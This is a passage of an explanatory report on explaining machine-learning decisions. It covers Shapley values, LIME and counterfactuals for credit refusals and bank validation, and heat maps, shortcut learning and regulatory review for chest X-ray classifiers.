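risk = −0.03 + 0.36 × debt + 0.26 × late payments
```

Each feature is 1 at the applicant's value and 0 at the typical one. For the applicant, the fit gives a risk of 0.59, very close to the network's 0.60. For a typical applicant, it gives an impossible risk of −0.03, because it is only meant to hold near the applicant being explained. With equal weights, the coefficients become 0.30 and 0.20, the same as the Shapley values. Somebody chooses the weighting, and here that choice changed debt's score by a fifth.

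In this step, LIME gives higher weights to altered copies whose inputs are similar to the original's, and the importance of a factor comes from the fitted model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, gives a confusing account of this, describing LIME as giving higher weights to risk factors that produce similar outputs.

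### Counterfactual explanations and the choice of method

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the application that would reverse the decision. The software searches for the nearest application with an estimated risk of 0.25 or less. To compare changes in different features, such as a thousand dollars and one late payment, developers commonly divide each change by how much that feature usually varies between people.

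If risk rises linearly between the figures in the table, the applicant with three late payments would qualify by cutting their debt to about $6,800. Removing the late payments alone would lower the risk only to 0.30, which is still a refusal, but removing them and cutting the debt to $16,000 would be enough. There are therefore at least two good counterfactuals, but only the first helps someone who can't erase their payment history. Developers have to specify in the search which features people can change.

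The same figures show that a list of reasons is a poor guide to getting approved. Late payments were by far the biggest reason when the applicant was compared with people who only just passed, yet fixing them would not have been enough. Conversely, the statement "You would have qualified with $6,800 of debt" does not mention late payments, so on its own it probably omits a principal reason that Regulation B requires. A bank can add the statement to the notice but should not word it as a promise, because the network may have changed by the time the applicant reapplies.

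An assessor can check a counterfactual in a single run by entering the changed application into the released network and seeing whether the network approves it. Checking that no smaller change would have worked takes much longer.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues regard global explanations as mainly a concern of developers, validators and regulators, and local ones as a concern of customers. They also suggest counterfactuals for lay people. That is sensible, although a US refusal notice needs an attribution first:

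| Audience | What they need to know | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | The main factors behind the refusal | Shapley values against a stated reference group, reduced to four or fewer reasons in words |
| Applicant planning to reapply | What would change the answer | A counterfactual limited to things people can change |
| Developer | Why the network behaves oddly near one case | LIME, with several weightings |
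| Validator or bank examiner | What the network relies on across all applications | Shapley values averaged over many cases, plus direct tests of the network |

### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods give different explanations of the same output. They first interviewed 25 data scientists from technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often run into such disagreements. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

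The researchers turned the interviewees' complaints into six measures. To see how the measures differ, suppose two methods each list the top four factors behind a refusal. The first lists debt, late payments, income and length of residence, all raising the risk. The second lists debt, late payments, savings and income, but shows late payments lowering it.

| Measure | What it counts | Result in the example |
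|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top factors that both methods list | 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both list in the same position | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both list with the same direction | 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the order of chosen features (here debt, late payments and income) | 1.00 |
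| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features in the same order | 1.00 |

Feature agreement matters most for a refusal notice because the notice doesn't have to rank its reasons. Direction matters too, since a factor that lowered the risk can't be a reason for refusal.

Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. These included German Credit, with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants, and COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, possibly because it has more features to rank. It was also at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, a much simpler model. On news articles, most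 pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on images divided into large regions, while two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, not because any of them is wrong. On COMPAS, plain gradients agreed consistently with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures how much a small change in a feature would move the output, while the second measures how much the feature contributed to the output. A person's debt can contribute a lot to a refusal even if another $100 of debt would make no difference.

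A further 25 people compared pairs of explanations in an online study. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date. Another third concerned how well an explanation matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses came from people who used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements. That figure comes from 14 people who had encountered disagreements in their own work, which is too small a sample for a reliable estimate.

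The follow-up *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training, so that developers can control how much the methods differ. A bank could then get a network whose explanations conflict less. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so a validator would still have to test whether the factors they agree on drove the decision.

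Pérez-Cruz and colleagues (2025) cite a 2025 article by Alonso-Robisco and Carbó that assesses how reliably SHAP explains credit decisions compared with permutation feature importance. The latter method shuffles one feature between applicants and measures the loss of accuracy. How reliable SHAP is matters more than whether the two methods agree. Still, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the lack of a universally accepted measure of a correct explanation among the main limits of these techniques.

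### Rudin's case for simpler models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should avoid black-box models altogether. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that a separate explanation can never be completely faithful, because one that matched the network everywhere could replace it. An explanation that matches the network in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the people relying on it don't know which cases those are.

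Rudin also claims that models people can follow are usually no less accurate than black boxes on structured data with meaningful features, such as credit records. Rudin suggests a rule for some high-stakes decisions that would forbid deploying a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.

Figures in the appendix to Krishna and colleagues' paper support the second claim. On German Credit, logistic regression was right for 74% of test applicants, a neural network for 70%, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) for 75% and boosted trees for 69%. On COMPAS, logistic regression and the neural network both scored 84%. The network brought no visible benefit, although the German Credit test had only 200 applicants, so its four-point gap amounts to eight people and does not show that the simpler model is better. A bank with millions of past loans might well find a benefit,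 since neural networks tend to gain more from extra data.

A broader comparison is consistent with this. In a 2023 *Harvard Business Review* article, Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens reported that black-box and interpretable models were similarly accurate on almost 70% of nearly 100 benchmark datasets. On the rest, the choice of model did affect accuracy.

Critics reply that a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot to a lender. If a network prevents 200 defaults among 100,000 loans, and each default costs $6,000, it saves $1.2 million. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that banning complex models that perform clearly better could stop banks from managing risk well, but they also cite Canada's bank supervisor, which holds that complexity does not always bring accuracy.

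People may also overrate how well they understand an interpretable model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models left people less able to spot and correct mistakes.

Rudin's first claim applies best to LIME, which builds an imitation of the network. Exact Shapley values and counterfactuals come from the network's own outputs, so they contain no imitation error, but Shapley values depend on the choice of baseline and counterfactuals on the measure of distance. Rudin's objection is therefore narrower but still stands, because a bank has to defend those choices to an applicant who would have seen other reasons under a different setting.

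Rudin's position is the better starting point for credit scoring. Simple models do well on this kind of data, and the reasons for a refusal can be calculated from an additive scorecard by subtraction. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe a practical version of Rudin's rule, based on a 2023 report by the European Banking Authority, in which supervisors require developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. Developers could run both models in a variety of scenarios and show how much better the complex one performs. An assessor can ask for this comparison before reading any explanations.

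### What the validators do

Until April 2026, US banks organised validation around SR 11-7, a supervisory letter from 2011. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which it issued with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance excludes generative AI and agents but applies to other AI models, including credit-scoring networks. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

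The new guidance keeps "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. The last condition is easy to neglect, but without it the lending department can ignore a validator who finds that the refusal reasons depend on an undocumented baseline.

Validation starts with conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design and its assumptions make sense. For a scorecard, the validator can examine each factor and its points. For models where a review of the theory is less practical, the Federal Reserve suggests alternatives such as "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models", but it doesn't name a measure or set a standard for one. The validators of the credit network could raise the number of late payments step by step in 1,000 applications and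 count how often the estimated risk falls, which should hardly ever happen. They could also train a logistic regression on the same data, use it as a benchmark, and study the applicants for whom the two models' estimates differ most.

Outcomes analysis compares the network's estimates with what happened. Among 1,000 loans with an estimated default risk of 0.12, about 120 should default. The bank can't run this test on the applicants it refused, who are the people it owes an explanation, because they never got a loan to repay.

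Outcomes analysis cannot show whether the reasons were right, because a network can predict defaults well while the bank sends out the wrong reasons. The validators need a separate test, for example on 200 past refusals. They replace the values of the factors named in each notice with those of the reference group, rerun the version of the network that made the decision, and count how many refusals turn into approvals. They then repeat this with an equal number of other factors. If replacing the named factors reverses only a few more refusals than replacing the others, the notices are unreliable. The validators should also compare the wording of each reason with the input behind it, because a notice can misdescribe a correctly identified input.

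After approval, monitoring checks whether the network still performs as expected when customers or the economy change. SR 26-2 covers documentation in one short paragraph, mainly as a way to support continuity and track recommendations. Refusal reasons require more detailed records than this, because validators repeating the test above need the exact model version, the reference group, the explanation settings and the application as the network received it.

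Many banks buy their models, and the Federal Reserve recognises that vendors may withhold code, data or methods. It still considers it important for banks to validate these products, which includes understanding their design and the data used to develop them. A bank with access only to a model's outputs can run the substitution test, but it will struggle to judge whether the model is conceptually sound.

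### What supervisors expect

SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poorly managed models. A false refusal notice violates Regulation B regardless of how the bank organises its validation.

The change also removed the most explicit US text on explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe a 2021 handbook in which the OCC told examiners to consider whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds that handbook, along with 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. It also announces a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI.

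Regulators now raise AI in routine bank examinations, according to a June Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

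Canada has gone in the other direction with *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and mentions explainability at most stages of a model's life. When proposing a model, its owner considers how much explainability it needs. The development standards include explainability requirements that vary with the model's purpose and effect on customers. Independent reviewers confirm that its outputs are "appropriately explainable", and at deployment the bank reviews the requirements again and passes explanations to the people who need them. According to its covering letter, OSFI included several of these passages because firms asked for more guidance during the consultation.

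OSFI also lists what a bank must record about each model that carries real risk, including its version, reviewer, approver, data sources, limitations and last review date. An assessor could learn from this inventory who approved the credit network and when. The inventory does not include explanation settings or a reference group, so a bank could complete every entry and still be unable to reproduce a refusal notice. OSFI lets a bank approve a model with known weaknesses if the bank has compensating measures or a justification.

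Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would extend that tolerance to explainability. They suggest supervisors could allow a complex model that falls slightly short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic mechanisms that halt the model in extreme conditions. For models that set a bank's minimum capital, supervisors could restrict the types of loan they cover or set a floor for their results.

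Such a waiver could work for a model that only the bank relies on, since more capital or closer monitoring can offset some of the risk. It would not help with refusals, because ECOA gives the applicant a right to the specific reasons, and a bank supervisor's guidance on model risk can't waive that right.

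## A chest X-ray classifier: heat maps and medical device review

The bank's network had 20 named inputs, so its explanations could be lists of words. A chest X-ray classifier receives a grid of pixels, and no single pixel means anything to a doctor, so developers usually explain its output with a heat map, also called a saliency map. Heat maps have helped researchers find serious faults in such classifiers, but there is much less evidence that they help a doctor judge one patient's result.

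### Classifiers that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the first two and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. The network's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training hospitals, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

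Even the AUC of 0.931 on the mixed X-rays was misleading. The AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The network did better on the mixture because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH's, so it could score well largely by recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the images, would give an AUC of 0.861.

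A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals. Heat maps of this network highlighted the corners of the image and the metal token that technicians place there to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the token would not have solved the problem. The researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

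These maps came from the hospital detector, so they show which cues were available, not which ones the pneumonia network used. An experiment with five training sets, each with the same overall rate of pneumonia, gave better evidence of what the network used. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, its AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its AUC was 0.899 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be due to chance.

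In a more extreme case, several teams early in the COVID-19 pandemic trained classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so the classifiers could use any difference between the sources to predict the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied the shortcuts that such classifiers learn. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. In the second, both kinds came from the same region of Spain. They trained a network on each dataset and tested it on the other. They report that the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one network and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other.

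Heat maps highlighted the markers labeling the left and right sides of the body, arrows drawn on the images, and the image edges. To test the markers' effect, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. Only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised it more.

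The outside data showed that something was wrong and how much accuracy was at stake, but not the cause. The heat maps suggested possible causes, and the swaps confirmed them. Each source of evidence also missed something. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets, so a network that relied on position would keep some of its accuracy in the outside test. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's scanners stored images with inverted colours. A network could distinguish that department's images from the wards' every time, but Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand. The inversion affected the whole image, so there was no particular location for a heat map to mark.

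### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is the most common way to make these maps. It works on convolutional networks, whose last image-processing layer produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each feature map records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used a typical network, which turns an X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels into 1,024 feature maps of 10 × 10 cells. To explain a pneumonia score *S*, the method has four steps:

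1. Run the network and keep the feature maps.
2. For each feature map, calculate how much *S* would change if each cell rose slightly (the gradient), and average over the cells. The average is that map's weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results together.
4. Set negative values to zero and stretch the grid to the size of the X-ray.

In symbols, with *A(k, i, j)* for the cell in row *i* and column *j* of feature map *k*, and *Z* for the number of cells in a map:

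```
weight(k)  = (1/Z) × Σ over i, j of ∂S/∂A(k, i, j)
map(i, j)  = max(0, Σ over k of weight(k) × A(k, i, j))
```

Each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, a tenth of the image's width, so Grad-CAM can't separate a thin wire from the lung behind it, which makes shortcuts harder to find. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the borders of the heart, where a radiologist would hope to see them. A finer gradient-based method gave a similar picture but also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. Another limitation of Grad-CAM is that step 4 discards all the evidence against pneumonia.

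### Integrated gradients

A plain gradient measures how much a small change in one pixel would move the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that it fails when the score has levelled off. Suppose a pneumonia score depends only on the cloudiness of one patch of lung. The score equals the cloudiness up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If a patient's cloudiness is 2, a small change does not affect the score, so the gradient is zero and the patch gets no credit, although it is the only reason for the score.

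Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline image, often completely black, and changing it gradually into the real one. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the total change in the pixel:

```
IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂F(b + t × (x − b)) / ∂x(i) dt
```

*F* is the network's score, *x* the real image, *b* the baseline and *t* the fraction of the way from one to the other. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a number of equal steps. With five steps from 0 to 2, the example goes as follows:

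| Step | Cloudiness | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.4, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 0.8. The score rose by 1, so five steps were too few. With 101 steps, the attribution is 0.99.

Exact integrated gradients add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of that difference. They advise developers to compare the total with the score difference and add steps if the two don't match. An assessor can ask for both numbers with every map.

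Completeness only confirms that the arithmetic is right. As with Shapley values, somebody has to choose a baseline, and a pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of zero however the network uses it. A black baseline is therefore an awkward choice for a collapsed lung, which appears as an unusually dark area. DeGrave and colleagues used a variant called expected gradients, which averages over many baselines. Their baselines were the COVID-negative X-rays from the training data.

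There is no single correct way to divide credit for a score among the inputs. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms lead to integrated gradients, but that each set fixes the kind of method and the path from the baseline in advance.

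### The 2018 sanity checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that a heat-map method should pass before anyone relies on it. In the first, the tester replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and remakes the map after each layer. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that hardly changes can't be showing what the trained network learned. In the second, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a new network until it has memorised them, and compares its maps with those of the original network.

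The researchers ran the tests on photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

| Method | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The map changed substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed substantially | Pass |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Positive and negative values were scrambled, but the outline of the object stayed visible | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | Random weights left the map almost unchanged | Fail |

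Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values at every layer, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's. Both produce sharp, attractive pictures, but Adebayo and colleagues showed that these closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained network. The mixed result for integrated gradients should worry a reviewer who judges by eye, because the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of the network had lost their trained weights.

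A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights. If a faulty program moved the cells of every Grad-CAM map to the wrong places in the same way, the maps would still change with the weights, so they would pass with the same score despite being useless. The test is a way to reject methods, but even a rejection may not be final. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained two objects and only one of them determined the label.

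### Heat maps against radiologists' markings

Another common test is to compare the map with where a radiologist would point. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven located findings significantly worse than radiologists did. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM did better in an earlier study by Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, which tracked the eyes of five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched each other's.

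Heat maps from newer networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai and colleagues used the same set of radiologists' markings as Saporta's team and counted a hit whenever the brightest point of the map fell inside the marked area. Radiologists scored 0.888, while Grad-CAM scored 0.575 on a convolutional network and 0.381 on a vision transformer, a newer design that processes the image as a sequence of patches.

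However, agreement with radiologists measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The COVID-19 maps that exposed the markers would have failed this test.

*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) measured both how well heat maps agreed with radiologists and how well they matched the network's behaviour. For 984 findings that radiologists had boxed, the researchers covered each cell of a 16 × 16 grid in turn, recorded how much the network's score changed, and checked whether the heat map ranked the cells in the same order. Their method, PACE, overlapped the radiologists' boxes more than an ordinary class activation map did, at least when a loose overlap counted. But it matched the network's behaviour less well on all three network designs. A manufacturer that picks a heat map by how well it agrees with radiologists could therefore choose the less faithful one.

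Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that covering part of an image may lower the score just because the network has never seen an X-ray with a blank square in it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which covers breast MRI, adds that results vary with the size of the patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the score of the predicted class or the correct one. An assessor who repeats a developer's test therefore needs these settings in the explanation record.

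Results for one kind of model may not carry over to another. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) examined medical vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. To pass the paper's three tests, a heat map had to overlap the radiologist's box more than it overlapped random boxes, match detailed outlines, and mark patches whose removal changed the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one test, while conventional chest X-ray classifiers passed all three.

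### Do the maps reveal wrong answers?

A hospital would like a heat map to warn it when the network is wrong about a patient. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per network at the NIH (where both networks were trained), Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect. For each map, the researchers calculated how strongly the attribution was concentrated in the chest, compared with an even spread over the image. If the maps work as a warning, attribution should be less concentrated in the chest for false alarms than for correct findings.

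The heat maps mostly failed to distinguish correct flags from false ones. The researchers measured this with an AUC, where 0.5 means guessing. For the convolutional network, the maps scored 0.484 at the NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's confidence, meaning how far its score lay above the cut-off, did better at every site, with 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685. Adding the maps to a confidence-based error detector tuned at the NIH never raised its AUC by more than 0.011.

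In Hanoi, adding the maps made the convolutional network's error detector worse. Among equally confident flags, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the NIH but less likely to be wrong in Hanoi. A manufacturer that had calibrated a warning on map concentration at one hospital would therefore have shipped a warning that marked the more reliable flags as suspect at the other. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the flags cut the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50.3%.

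These results arise because, when the network is confident and wrong, it has usually responded to some area of the chest as it would to disease, and the map marks that area just as it would for a real case. For many convolutional networks, the cells of the map before step 4 also add up to a fixed multiple of the score, apart from a constant, so the map only spreads the score over the image and gives no independent evidence that the score is right. Both networks passed the weight-randomisation test, so the failure shows how little a pass guarantees in practice.

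The study involved no doctors and tested only one summary of each heat map, and that summary would not reveal a network misled by a tube inside the chest. The researchers also found a more urgent fault than anything in the maps. At the cut-off chosen on NIH data, the convolutional network detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs (oedema) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked Stanford's patients reasonably well. A hospital could correct this by setting a new cut-off on a sample of its own X-rays.

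### Clinicians who saw explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment on how heat maps affect diagnosis. The researchers gave 457 US hospital clinicians short written cases with chest X-rays and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some cases came with the output of an ordinary AI model, and others came with the output of a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

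| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The maps should have helped clinicians recognize the biased models, but the improvement was only about two points and was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from roughly three points worse to seven points better, so the experiment does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. The clinicians also judged written cases, with no patient to examine and nobody to consult.

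A trial can also include some meaningless maps as a control, as *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) did. Three radiologists checked 160 X-rays for a collapsed lung, first with the model's prediction and then with a map as well. Ten of the maps were random patterns. If readers rate random patterns as useful, their ratings of the real maps are very weak evidence that those maps help. Three readers are too few for a firm conclusion, but a manufacturer could use the same design.

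### The argument over individual decisions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, argue that current methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. A heat map marks a region but doesn't show which feature of it mattered. If the map covers part of a lung, the network may have responded to a patch of infection or to the texture of the image there. Doctors have to interpret the map themselves, and they tend to assume that the network responded to what a doctor would look for. The method may also be wrong about a particular image, and nobody can tell from the map. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that doctors should rely on thorough testing of the model, including at other hospitals, and that explanations are better suited to developers and auditors looking for faults across many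 cases.

DeGrave and colleagues had concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their position is closer to that of Ghassemi's team than it sounds, because they used heat maps to form a suspicion about the model and then tested that suspicion by altering images, which is a use Ghassemi's team accepts.

Clinicians and regulators disagree more directly. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report by the UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, describes a 2025 workshop where participants held that explanations let clinicians accept or override a recommendation with confidence, and that without them people may trust the system blindly. This hope is reasonable, but in Jabbour's trial, the obvious test of it, explanations did not reliably help clinicians override a biased model.

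A better objection is that test results are averages, while a doctor has one patient, who may belong to a group that the network performs poorly on. Testing at other hospitals doesn't remove this problem. But the objection shows only that doctors need information about the individual case, and in Chapagai's study the network's confidence provided more of it than the heat map did. On present evidence, Ghassemi's team is right about heat maps for single patients, though its argument applies less well to inherently interpretable models.

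### What device reviewers ask for

In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the MHRA jointly published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of guiding principles. According to the MHRA's summary, the principles cover who needs information about a device, why they need it, what kind they need, and where, when and how they should get it. This information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, where available, logic. A manufacturer of a black-box model can therefore follow the principles without giving a reason for each output.

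The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is more detailed. It recommends what to include in an application to market a device, such as a description of the model and its data, test results for different groups of patients, labelling for users, and plans for monitoring performance after release. It does not require an explanation of every output for approval. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, does not bind manufacturers.

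A manufacturer that displays heat maps takes on extra work because users will act on them. A reviewer can reasonably ask whether the maps accurately show what the network relied on and whether doctors make better decisions with them. Leaving the maps out of an X-ray classifier and reporting the network's confidence instead may be easier to defend.

British guidance on risk management comes closer to requiring explanations. According to the MHRA, BS/AAMI 34971:2023 defines explainability as presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way that people can understand. If a model is too opaque for this, the manufacturer should justify the gap and reduce the risk in other ways. Participants in the MHRA's workshop wanted separate criteria for each user group and suggested a standard template for explainability statements, which describe in plain terms how a product reaches its outputs.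 The workshop report is not MHRA policy.

### Explanations in the NHS hazard log and safety case

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log, which lists each way the software could harm a patient, the measures against it and the evidence that those measures work. They also require a clinical safety case, the argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. Neither standard specifies what evidence to include about why a model produces a given output.

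*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework to fill this gap. The framework adds explanations to existing documents at five checkpoints and requires no new documents. The last column of the table below applies these checkpoints to an invented pneumonia classifier.

| Checkpoint | Document | Explanation evidence | Pneumonia classifier |
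|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Hazard log | Global explanations that reveal bias or odd dependencies | Heat maps averaged over 5,000 X-rays highlight the left and right markers |
| Validation and verification | Risk management file, safety case | Local explanations and counterfactual checks | Scores before and after swapping the markers |
| Clinical evaluation | Clinical evaluation report | Tests with clinicians | Radiologists read X-rays with and without maps, including cases the network gets wrong |
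| Risk control | Clinical safety case | A summary that links explanations to hazards and measures | The argument that the markers no longer affect the result |
| Surveillance after release | Surveillance plan and reports | Changes in explanations over time | Monthly share of attribution outside the chest |

An entry in this classifier's hazard log might read:

> HAZ-07. The network gives a higher pneumonia score to X-rays that carry the ward scanner's marker, so it could miss pneumonia in a patient from another department. Evidence: pasting the marker onto 500 X-rays without pneumonia raised the number flagged from 40 to 95. Measure: the software blanks out all markers before the network receives the image. Check: on the released version, pasting the marker changes the number flagged from 40 to 41.

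The team found this hazard using the heat maps, but the entry relies on the pasting test, which an assessor can repeat. The safety case would still need results from other hospitals, because blanking out the markers removes only the most visible cue. Zech and colleagues found cues to the hospital's identity in most regions of the image.

Gigiu's own example is a simulated early-warning system for sepsis. Shapley values showed that the model relied heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, which could lead it to miss unusual cases. This risk became a new entry in the hazard log. A second analysis after retraining showed a better balance. LIME explanations that matched expected physiology went into the safety case.

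The last step is the weak point because it checks plausibility, not faithfulness. None of the five checkpoints requires a faithfulness test, although the counterfactual checks come close. Gigiu partly recognises the problem and treats explanations as supporting evidence that can't replace tests of performance, bias and safety. The framework also recommends reporting how stable the explanations are and keeping each one under version control with the model it describes.

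When Gigiu published the framework in November 2025, nobody had tested it in a working NHS service. Gigiu suggested a pilot in the AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for trying out regulation on real products. Its second phase ran until March 2026 with seven candidates, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*. Gigiu's next step was to build a prototype model and fill in the safety documents from its actual explanations.

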